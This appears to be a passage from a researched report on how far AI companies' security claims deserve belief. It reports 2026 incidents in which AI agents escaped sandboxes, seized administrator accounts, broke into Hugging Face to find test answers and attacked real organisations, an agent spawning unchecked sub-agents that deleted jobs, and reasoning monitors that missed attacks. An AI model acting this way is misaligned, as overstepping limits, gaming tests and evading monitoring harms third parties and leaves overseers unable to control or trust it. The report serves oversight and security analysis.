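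Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that the policy did not cover the attack Habryka described, and that this point was separate from Clinton's. The two replies are consistent if cloud data centres get the same protections as everywhere else, and those protections are not meant to stop a provider's own executives. Karnofsky also doubted that the companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at current levels of AI. At this level he was concerned about terrorists, and he thought that stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that threat.

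The disagreement then depended on what "insider" meant. Habryka said everyone he had asked took it to mean people who work at Anthropic. Karnofsky cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, which he thought supported a broader reading. He said he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights, but Anthropic's definition refers to access to "systems that process model weights". He wrote that he had asked around and was still unsure why it used those words.

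Each reading gives a different verdict on the same executive, who runs a data centre but has no permission to see the weights:

| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | Is the executive covered by Anthropic's claim? | If he could steal the weights |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic employee with access to systems that process the weights | Yes, as a corporate spy | The claim is false |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to those systems | No | The claim is unaffected |
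| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to the weights | Yes, because he lacks authorisation | The claim is false |

As Karnofsky reads it, the claim depends on whether people like this executive could take the weights. He guessed that it would be quite difficult for them, though he wasn't confident. Another participant argued that good cloud systems make it impossible. Amazon builds its servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps in Amazon's claims about it. The reply was that hackers have a long record of defeating hardware they can handle freely. A design that stops an administrator from logging in may not stop a team that can open the machine. The review is therefore good evidence that the design would stop a curious technician, but weaker evidence that it would stop a team with an executive's protection.

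Habryka thought such a theft unlikely, putting the chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers, with no exception for those who seem unlikely to try. That is a fair reading of the policy, but the low probability still matters when deciding how worried to be about the weights.

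The definition also determines how many people the claim leaves out. Habryka had expected 50 to 100, and thought the broad reading implied 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. If outsiders had a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining control of each person in a year, as in the earlier illustration, their chance of gaining control of at least one would be 7% with 75 people and 92% with 2,500.

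Habryka's reading seems more natural for that document, because Anthropic listed corporate espionage teams separately from its own employees. In a wider sense, though, anyone who maintains the machines is an insider, regardless of employer. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. But the February 2026 Risk Report repeats the phrase about systems that process the weights and leaves unclear whether a partner's staff count. Version 3.4 of the policy contains no definition.

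### What outsiders can tell

Even if a company's security standard were perfectly worded, customers couldn't tell whether the company meets it. Stein-Perlman says in a footnote to his post on AI Lab Watch that AI companies' security is opaque. A company cannot simply demonstrate its level of security, even if it wants to. Its competitors will therefore reasonably suspect it of cutting corners, which gives them a reason to do the same.

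He slightly overstates the case, because a company can prove that its security falls short by publishing a successful attack. Proving that its security is adequate is harder, for the reasons Herley gives. But it could publish much more than a list of controls, including how many times testers had tried to steal the weights in the past year, how skilled they were, what access they started with and how far they got.

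In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers graded companies' safety frameworks, giving Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. They relied on public documents and companies' survey answers, and did not try to break into any systems. The index has no separate grade for security, so a company with excellent documents and weak security could score well. The reviewers found that frameworks rarely use numerical thresholds and that independent oversight is weak across the industry. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development, which is a reason to doubt that any of these companies' security standards will last.

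### The case for secrecy

Companies say they withhold details to avoid helping thieves. Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 controls only in general terms when it published them in October 2024, and said it had balanced transparency against the need to protect sensitive information. Under its current policy, it may redact Risk Reports to comply with the law, protect trade secrets and privacy, or keep dangerous information from the public. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to justify it briefly.

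The appendix to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls, and the report notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have some limitation, but cannot tell whether it is trivial or would let a thief get past the control.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a sound control should still work after it is made public, helps separate good reasons for secrecy from bad ones. A company risks little by naming its controls, but publishing an unrepaired gap could show thieves where to start. Anthropic's 2024 plan also included decoys, such as fake model weights, that raise an alarm when somebody accesses them. Anthropic could safely say that it uses decoys, but not which files they are.

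Redacting caveats works best against weaker attackers, such as a criminal gang, which may never see them. Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom a foreign state might bribe or hack. Until July, it shared the full version with all staff who had ordinary clearance, but it narrowed the group because some of the information had become too sensitive. A defender who wants to resist a capable state should assume that the state already has the redacted caveats.

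These claims are vaguer than they need to be. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and it could add two details to each one without telling a thief anything useful. It could state the probability that an attacker covered by its security standard will steal the model weights before the next report, and it could say whether an Amazon technician counts as an insider.

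## How AI companies' security judgments fared in 2026

Outsiders cannot check how well Anthropic or OpenAI protects its model weights, but in the summer of 2026 both companies published detailed accounts of other security judgments they had got wrong. Most of these concerned tests of their own models. Before releasing a model, a company sets it hacking tasks to learn how much damage it could do. The model works as an agent, planning and acting over many steps without a person directing it. Staff switch off the public version's safeguards, which would hide what the model can do, and rely instead on a sandbox, a set of computers cut off from everything else.

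### The sandbox that OpenAI had tested

OpenAI (2026) described its sandbox as "highly isolated" in its first statement about the Hugging Face incident, on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, adds that the company had "tested and validated" it. The sandbox had no direct internet connection. Agents could download software only through a service on OpenAI's network, but that service could reach the internet.

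Agents found this way out long before anyone at OpenAI understood what they were doing. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent left the first message for other agents on the service on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had used it to get online. Around then, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop it.

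On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the service. Staff investigated and found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff then rebuilt the service, closed the flaw they had identified, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet by a different route.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they expected to find the answers to their test there. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

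OpenAI's decision to restart the tests was also a security judgment, and it proved wrong within about a day. Staff had closed one known flaw, but these attackers had already shown they could find new ones. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although the on-call staff had linked the June alarm to it eight days earlier.

The agents persisted partly because of the test itself. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had listed unauthorised internet traffic among the risks its sandbox should prevent, but had not allowed for agents that would spend days looking for a way to cheat on tasks they could not do.

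Hugging Face found the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, after another alarm, OpenAI's staff found agents attacking the company's internal network. This activity had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. A day later the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of its own breach, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

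In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the 19 July alarm. OpenAI also credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on Hugging Face's servers. It did not mention the June alarm or what staff saw in May, which it may not yet have connected to the break-in.

The clean-up gives some idea of how much had gone unnoticed. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and shut down 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July they had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

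OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It removed the download service from the sandbox, restricted the network and paused part of its training. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, was still on hold. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. In June, staff who were unsure let the activity continue.

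OpenAI now says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, the company already used AI programs to read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had studied this attack and improved its monitoring in response, so the result may be weak evidence that the monitors would catch a new kind of attack. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had received one two weeks before the break-in.

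### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for similar failures. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration had left internet access open during hacking tests built by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Anthropic had believed the tests ran without internet access, and Claude's instructions included the same claim. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

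In the most serious incident, the test's fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. Claude attacked the real company in four test sessions and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran during the hour or so it was online. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

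Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access". A run is one logged test session (Fortune, 2026). Claude broke into real systems in six of these runs. Anthropic says only that access was possible, so Zvi Mowshowitz overstates the finding when he writes that Claude had open, unintended access 141,006 times. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the figure covered, and asked whether the company could now affirm that there had been only three incidents.

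There had been at least four incidents. In August, Anthropic was gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found a set of tests with internet access that its first search had missed. They included a January incident that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic says in a later report that it then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

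That result is reassuring, but the search was tested on only four known incidents. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also tested new monitors, which read models' reasoning, on the three incidents it had first disclosed, and they missed the one with the booby-trapped package. In that run, Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion.

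The original mistake was easy to find, because trying to load a web page shows in seconds whether a computer can reach the internet. Anthropic now wants its partners to check this before every evaluation. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of work, which also left plenty of time to notice the attacks. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored only some high-risk tests as they happened and generally reviewed a sample of records afterwards.

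By the security blogger's interpretation in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the incidents fell in a category of traffic from which Anthropic's monitors sampled only 0.2%. If the monitors picked individual requests at random, they would have an 86% chance of reading at least one from a run of 1,000. But a single request read out of context can look like an ordinary step in a hacking exercise.

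Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed too. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It was cautiously optimistic, partly because its newest model had stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. Researchers later reran that model from different points in the record, and it usually continued the attack, so the fact that it stopped the first time may have been luck.

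Anthropic now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation, and that Claude pursued its task recklessly. It admits that what Claude wrote did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. Anthropic had accepted Claude's own account of the attack, much as an outsider might accept a company's account of its security.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had started a company-wide security drive in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic said the drive had failed to cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

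Anthropic also says that its internal security was not a contributing factor, because the mistake was in another company's environment. That is right if "internal security" means only the protection of Anthropic's own network, but too generous if it also includes deciding where to run a powerful model without safeguards and whether to check the connection first.

### Eleven months without filters

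Anthropic's longest known lapse of this kind involved contractors' chats with its models. The company pays outside vendors for these workers, who rate the models' answers to help train later models. In May 2025 it began deploying models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on any of the traffic through the rating platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

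A setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a record of the requests that the filters would have flagged. The earlier formula for weighing a supplier's silence includes d, the chance that the company would notice and report a breach. For misuse on these platforms, d was zero for the filter logs, so eleven months without an alert from them were no evidence that nobody had misused the models.

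The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors could not have screened out a would-be weapons maker, who could probably have been hired by one of them. Most contractors could also hold open-ended conversations, not just rate fixed answers.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off. In it, Anthropic did not consider the rating platforms a possible source of risk, and it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". It raised that rating to "low" in August. The Next Web does not report who discovered the gap. In the month the gap ended, an outside tip revealed a separate problem on the same platforms, where contractors had used models including Mythos Preview without authorisation.

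Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them for misuse afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read everything people had written during the eleven months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which contractors tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the contractor exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

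The search is weakest for the 378 transcripts, most of which staff did not read. Anthropic says a red-teaming job would have suited a would-be weapons maker, and someone in that job could ask dangerous questions without seeming out of place. The 30 transcripts staff read were harmless, but at 95% confidence, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be worrying. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous questions.

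Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. This argument is sensible, since developing a weapon would probably take weeks of repeated help. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average about 2,660 each, so one person could have sought that help over many short conversations. Reading all of a contractor's conversations together would be a better check than measuring the length of each one.

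The company wrote that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, because overlooking one platform for eleven months suggests that the company's list of platforms may have other gaps.

In another case, according to the security blogger, Anthropic was not logging or monitoring the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs running there. Staff discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the problem, but its monitoring still does not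 cover every employee.

### Doubts behind the published ratings

A published risk rating can hide much disagreement. In its August report, Anthropic also raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a different danger, that its models might deliberately cause catastrophic harm in important settings. It cited recent incidents in cyber security tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

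Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal documents and messages review the draft. In the published review, the model wrote that employees had "genuinely contested" the increase, with senior staff on both sides. It also wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic accepted this criticism as fair.

Outsiders had doubted another part of the February report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low. This does not show that the risk was higher. Nobody can compute a Brier score for any of these ratings because Anthropic attaches no probabilities to "low" and "very low".

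The summer's incidents also led to more discussion of how fast companies should develop AI. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for companies to coordinate more on pacing, so that they wouldn't race each other at the expense of safety. Anthropic itself wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible. OpenAI wrote that keeping its safeguards ahead of the risks could require it to pace its models' capabilities.

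The phrase "many employees" does not give the share who signed, and those who did may have been more worried about competitors than about their own company's security. Anthropic's later report on the incidents is clearer evidence of doubt. Anthropic wrote there that its pre-release tests had not predicted the incidents, and that building tests to show how a model will behave in use is still an open research problem. It gave this as one reason for supporting a slower pace.

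Keeping a model for internal use does not remove the danger, since OpenAI had never planned to release the model that drove most of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic also has an internal model, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The Next Web reported that Model 2 had not been through the full set of pre-release tests. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave it a shorter review before using it, and at first used it only where controls were stronger.

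### Where the companies were not looking

The gaps lasted from weeks to almost a year:

| Mistake | Problem began | Company understood or ended it | Duration | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents could reach the internet | 26 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 8 weeks | An alarm about other activity, then evidence from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: first three test incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months | OpenAI's disclosure |
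| Anthropic: fourth test incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months | Gathering records for METR |
| Anthropic: missing filters | May 2025 | April 2026 | 11 months | Unclear |

All of these failures occurred outside the products that customers use. Anthropic left the rating platforms out of its February report and evaluations out of its April security drive. OpenAI left its hacking tests out of its monitoring, although those tests combined very capable models with unusually few safeguards. The officials who ran Britain's GovAssure reviews also left systems out, but they knew which ones.

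A list of controls would not have revealed the problem at either company. Anthropic could truthfully have listed its filters against biological weapons, and OpenAI its programs that read its models' reasoning, just as the managers of American weapons listed firewalls and access rules. An outsider would have needed to ask where each control was running and when someone had last checked it.

Anthropic could easily have checked for two of its mistakes. An employee could have typed a forbidden question into a contractor's account to see whether the filter blocked it, or tried to load a web page from inside Irregular's test environment. OpenAI's mistake was harder to catch, because an attempt to load a web page would have failed. Exposing it required a skilled, persistent attack on the download service, which OpenAI's own model was the first to carry out.

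Events outside the company often prompted staff to look for incidents. Anthropic's staff found three within about a day of starting their review, so the evidence had been easy to find for months. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models. Mowshowitz asks how the company can be sure of this when it noticed these attacks only after OpenAI's announcement.

The pattern has exceptions. OpenAI's own tools raised the alarms in June and July, though in June staff misjudged what they had found. Anthropic voluntarily reviewed its records after a competitor's incident. It had also let a METR employee spend three weeks attacking its monitoring system in February and March. The employee found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

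### How far these cases can be generalised

These cases cannot show how often the two companies' security judgments are wrong, because nobody has counted the judgments they got right. The companies must make thousands each year about networks, accounts and software, and a control that works produces no incident report.

Claude attacked real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic first searched, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how reliable the security judgment was. If a company leaves a door unlocked for three months, believing it is locked, the company is wrong for the whole three months, even if only six of the 141,006 people who pass the door go in.

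Some evidence counts in Anthropic's favour. The company ran automated monitors over records of recent tests inside its own sandboxes and found no case in which a model broke through to outside systems it was not supposed to reach. It found that models had used configuration mistakes, but none of these had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

Rates are easier to interpret when a tester reports every attempt. The security blogger describes a challenge that Britain's AI Security Institute ran 122 times in late July, deliberately giving the models internet access. In ten runs, about 8%, models took unauthorised action against real targets. That rate measures how the models behaved on one task, not how well anyone had judged a sandbox's security.

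Companies that disclose their failures also look worse than companies that don't. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, and says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. A company that never searches its old test records will have no incidents to report from them, so this evidence doesn't justify ranking Google DeepMind or xAI above Anthropic.

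Disclosing incidents does not make a company's earlier security judgments more accurate. The fairest way to assess those judgments is to compare what the company said before an incident with what it learned afterwards, which doesn't depend on how much its rivals disclose. The disclosure is also incomplete. Anthropic redacted one incident entirely from the August report, although the Claude model that reviewed the draft rated it among the most informative about the models' behaviour and argued that the company could have published a summary.

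Neither company has reported that anyone stole model weights in these incidents. Anthropic's hacking tests ran on separate equipment with no access to its sensitive systems, and the missing filters affected what contractors could ask a model, not whether they could copy it. The incidents do not refute either company's standard for protecting weights. They are indirect evidence about how carefully the companies check that their controls are running, but staff may well check the protections around weights more carefully than those around a test.

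OpenAI's case comes closer to a test of weight security. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and reached credentials for other internal systems. A human thief with the same control would have started from a much better position than most outside criminals, though OpenAI has not said whether that route could have led to any weights. The episode is evidence against the isolation of OpenAI's research network, but its alarm went off the same day, which is some evidence that its monitoring there works.

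## How much weight an AI company's own claim deserves

When an AI company says that its model weights are safe from thieves, customers and governments have to decide how far to believe it, usually without seeing the evidence. One argument for believing it very little draws on the record of defenders elsewhere:

1. Defenders in other fields tend to overrate their own security.
2. Their tests leave out some of the routes into the system.
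3. Attackers who know the system, or adapt to its defences, do better than the tests assume.
4. AI companies judge their security under the same conditions.
5. So an AI company's claim to be secure deserves little weight unless it comes with evidence that outsiders can check.

The conclusion is about how much the claim should change anyone's mind. It does not imply that the company's security is poor, since a company with excellent defences might make the same claim.

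### Whether the record elsewhere supports the argument

Defenders in other fields have a mixed record of judging themselves. Pentagon officials called their weapons secure, but testers found serious flaws in nearly every weapon they attacked. State agencies in New South Wales, however, reported weak defences and auditors agreed, while a Canadian intelligence unit was underconfident in its forecasts. Because audits and lawsuits draw attention to failures, overconfident defenders are probably easier to find in the record than cautious ones.

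A customer learns little from a company's claim to be secure if insecure companies make that claim nearly as often as secure ones do. This holds even if defenders are not overconfident. The evidence that insecure companies do this is also better than the evidence for overconfidence. Experience and self-declared expertise did not predict how well calibrated security experts were, and defenders rarely find out that they were wrong until somebody breaks in. A supplier that admits to doubts may also lose the sale, whether or not the doubts are justified.

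Tests leave out some routes of attack, but a gap does harm only if an attacker finds it, and real attackers also have limited time and money. In the studies from 2017, at most a fifth of software flaws were found again by someone else within a year. A company that fears only opportunistic criminals can therefore learn quite a lot from an incomplete test. The same test tells it much less about whether it could resist a foreign intelligence service, which can spend years on one target and use the routes that testers had to leave out.

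Most of the evidence on knowledgeable attackers comes from jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are a poor model of theft. Someone attacking a chatbot can try hundreds of messages and lose very little with each failure, whereas a thief who sets off an alarm may lose his access for good or go to prison. So the 2025 retest, in which attacks beat most of twelve defences more than 90% of the time, doesn't show how likely thieves are to copy a company's weights. Peter Williams's thefts from Trenchant are a closer comparison, but a single case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

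### Why AI companies might be different

The leading AI companies can afford some of the best security staff in the world, which is good evidence that they are harder to steal from. It is weaker evidence that they judge their own security accurately. Google had what many considered the world's best red team when one contestant broke into Chrome in 2024. OpenAI's staff are presumably very capable too, but after they restarted their hacking tests on 7 July, agents were back on the internet within about a day.

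The companies also use AI to look for flaws, as Mozilla did when it found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. The makers of the American weapons had nothing comparable in 2017. Such searches should leave fewer flaws in the companies' code, though attackers will probably soon have similar models. But several of the failures revealed in 2026 involved settings and connections that nobody had checked, such as the filters that stayed off for eleven months. AI can help find those too. Anthropic used Claude to search its old records, but only after OpenAI's disclosure gave its staff a reason to look.

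An AI company's own products can also attack it from inside, a difficulty that weapons makers did not face. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox or trying to avoid monitoring. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and the total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm, so the number is a poor measure of how insecure the companies are. But a company still working out what its agents did over the past few months is not in a good position to vouch for the security of the computers they ran on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

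Defenders of the companies have a stronger argument when they say that critics attack claims nobody made. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not cover states that specifically target the company, so a theft by one of them would not have refuted its claim. A narrow claim is also more likely to be true than a broad one, but a customer who knows which attackers the claim covers can work that out without the company's assurance. Some arithmetic helps to show how much the assurance itself adds.

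### How far a claim should move belief

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI company could keep criminal gangs away from its weights for a year. The company then announces that the weights are secure. The customer guesses that such a company would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. These numbers are invented to show the method.

Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 would be secure, and 285 of them would say so. The other 700 would be insecure, but 490 of them would also claim to be secure. Of the 775 companies making the claim, 285 would be right, so the customer's estimate should rise from 30% to about 37%.

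If p is the initial estimate that the system is secure, a is the chance of seeing the evidence if it is secure, and b is the chance of seeing the evidence if it is not, then the new estimate is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). For example, if 80% of secure companies and 20% of insecure ones would pass an outside test, passing it raises the estimate from 30% to 63%. The table shows how other evidence would change an initial estimate of 30%.

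| Evidence | Chance if secure | Chance if insecure | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company says it is secure | 95% | 70% | 37% |
| The company declines to say so | 5% | 30% | 7% |
| It passes an outside test | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| It fails that test | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| It passes a test that excluded the servers holding the weights | 80% | 70% | 33% |
| It hires three teams and announces that one could not get in | 99% | 49% | 47% |

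An outside test can be weaker evidence than the company's own assurance. If the testers may not touch the servers that hold the weights, an insecure company will pass nearly as often as a secure one, so a pass is little evidence of security. A company can also make a good test less informative by choosing which results to publish. If an insecure company hires three teams, and each independently has a 20% chance of passing it, the company has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass to announce. Customers therefore need to know how many tests a company commissioned as well as the result of the one it published.

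An honest company's claim deserves more belief, but only somewhat more. Suppose 70% of insecure companies call themselves secure, with 20% lying and 50% sincerely mistaken. A customer who became certain that this company never lies would use 50% instead of 70%, and the company's claim would raise the customer's estimate that it is secure to 45% instead of 37%. Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 are good evidence of candour, but they also revealed sincere mistakes, which candour does not prevent.

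The same arithmetic applies to narrow claims. If the company promises only to keep out amateurs, the customer might think it 80% likely to succeed before hearing the claim and 84% likely afterward. She would be right to feel fairly confident, but nearly all of her confidence would come from the modesty of the promise.

Applying a flat discount, such as halving whatever probability a company states, would punish careful companies. A company that says 60% because it has found problems would end up at 30%, while a careless one that says 95% would end up at 47.5%. The careful company would look worse for admitting its doubts, which would give it a reason to keep quiet about them the next year.

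Nobody knows the true percentages, so the calculated answer is a guess that looks more precise than it is. The calculation is still useful because people can use it to find where they disagree. Someone who trusts the company's announcement and someone who ignores it may agree that the company would call its system secure if it were, but disagree about how often it would say so if the system were not. Evidence can help settle that disagreement.

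### What METR found when it checked the evidence

A company's evidence may fail to support its conclusion even if the conclusion is right. In its May 2026 review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. But it found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

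Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option staff could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 49%.

Five of the 16 survey participants at first chose something higher. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias the results in a reassuring direction. The survey's wording may have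 done the same, since it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Anthropic's public statements have also sounded more certain than its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and said the speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public statement was consistent with that figure, but it didn't tell readers how close to doubling the company thought it was.

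The difference mattered because faster research was one of the dangers Anthropic had promised to watch for. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take some of METR's work on trust too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half people working full time. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR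 could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Relying on METR's word for much of the evidence is weaker than seeing it, but better than relying on Anthropic's word, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

These reviews concern what models can do and how fast they are improving, so they are only indirect evidence about weight theft. METR noted in May that it lacked expertise in fields such as cyber security. One of METR's staff attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring for three weeks, but this mainly tested systems that watch AI agents. In a direct test of weight security, a team with a stated level of access would try to copy the weights, or a decoy of the same size.

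### Who can require a review

Anthropic's current policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and the redactions remove information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the board, the officer in charge of the policy or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can decide that the redactions meet the second condition. The Trust can also ask for a review at any other time, but that review may be private. Customers have no right under the policy to demand a review.

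Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. At least one reviewer sees each section of the report, with redactions only where the law or the company's legal rights require them. Reviewers cannot reveal confidential information but are otherwise free to publish criticism. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but even following them perfectly would not guarantee good security.

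In practice, Anthropic has allowed more reviews than the policy requires, on terms that have varied. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could edit the text of METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company made no redactions to it. A veto can mislead readers of published reviews because they cannot tell whether the company blocked others.

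Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, including company laptops, office space and internal tools for six people. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the company as saying that it cannot veto what the team publishes. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data and the design of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. METR's November assessment had looser terms, which let Anthropic redact anything not already public.

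Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too easy to shut out. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors, and that may be right. The paper was written a month before the new terms removed the veto. METR criticised the February report, so its ties do not guarantee praise. But its access still depends on Anthropic's permission, which gives METR some reason to be polite if it wants to return next year.

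Giving outsiders deeper access to a model also creates security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study, lists seven, including theft of the model, stolen logins and access that continues after the work ends. It describes a standoff in which companies restrict access for fear of leaks, while evaluators lack the information to do their job.

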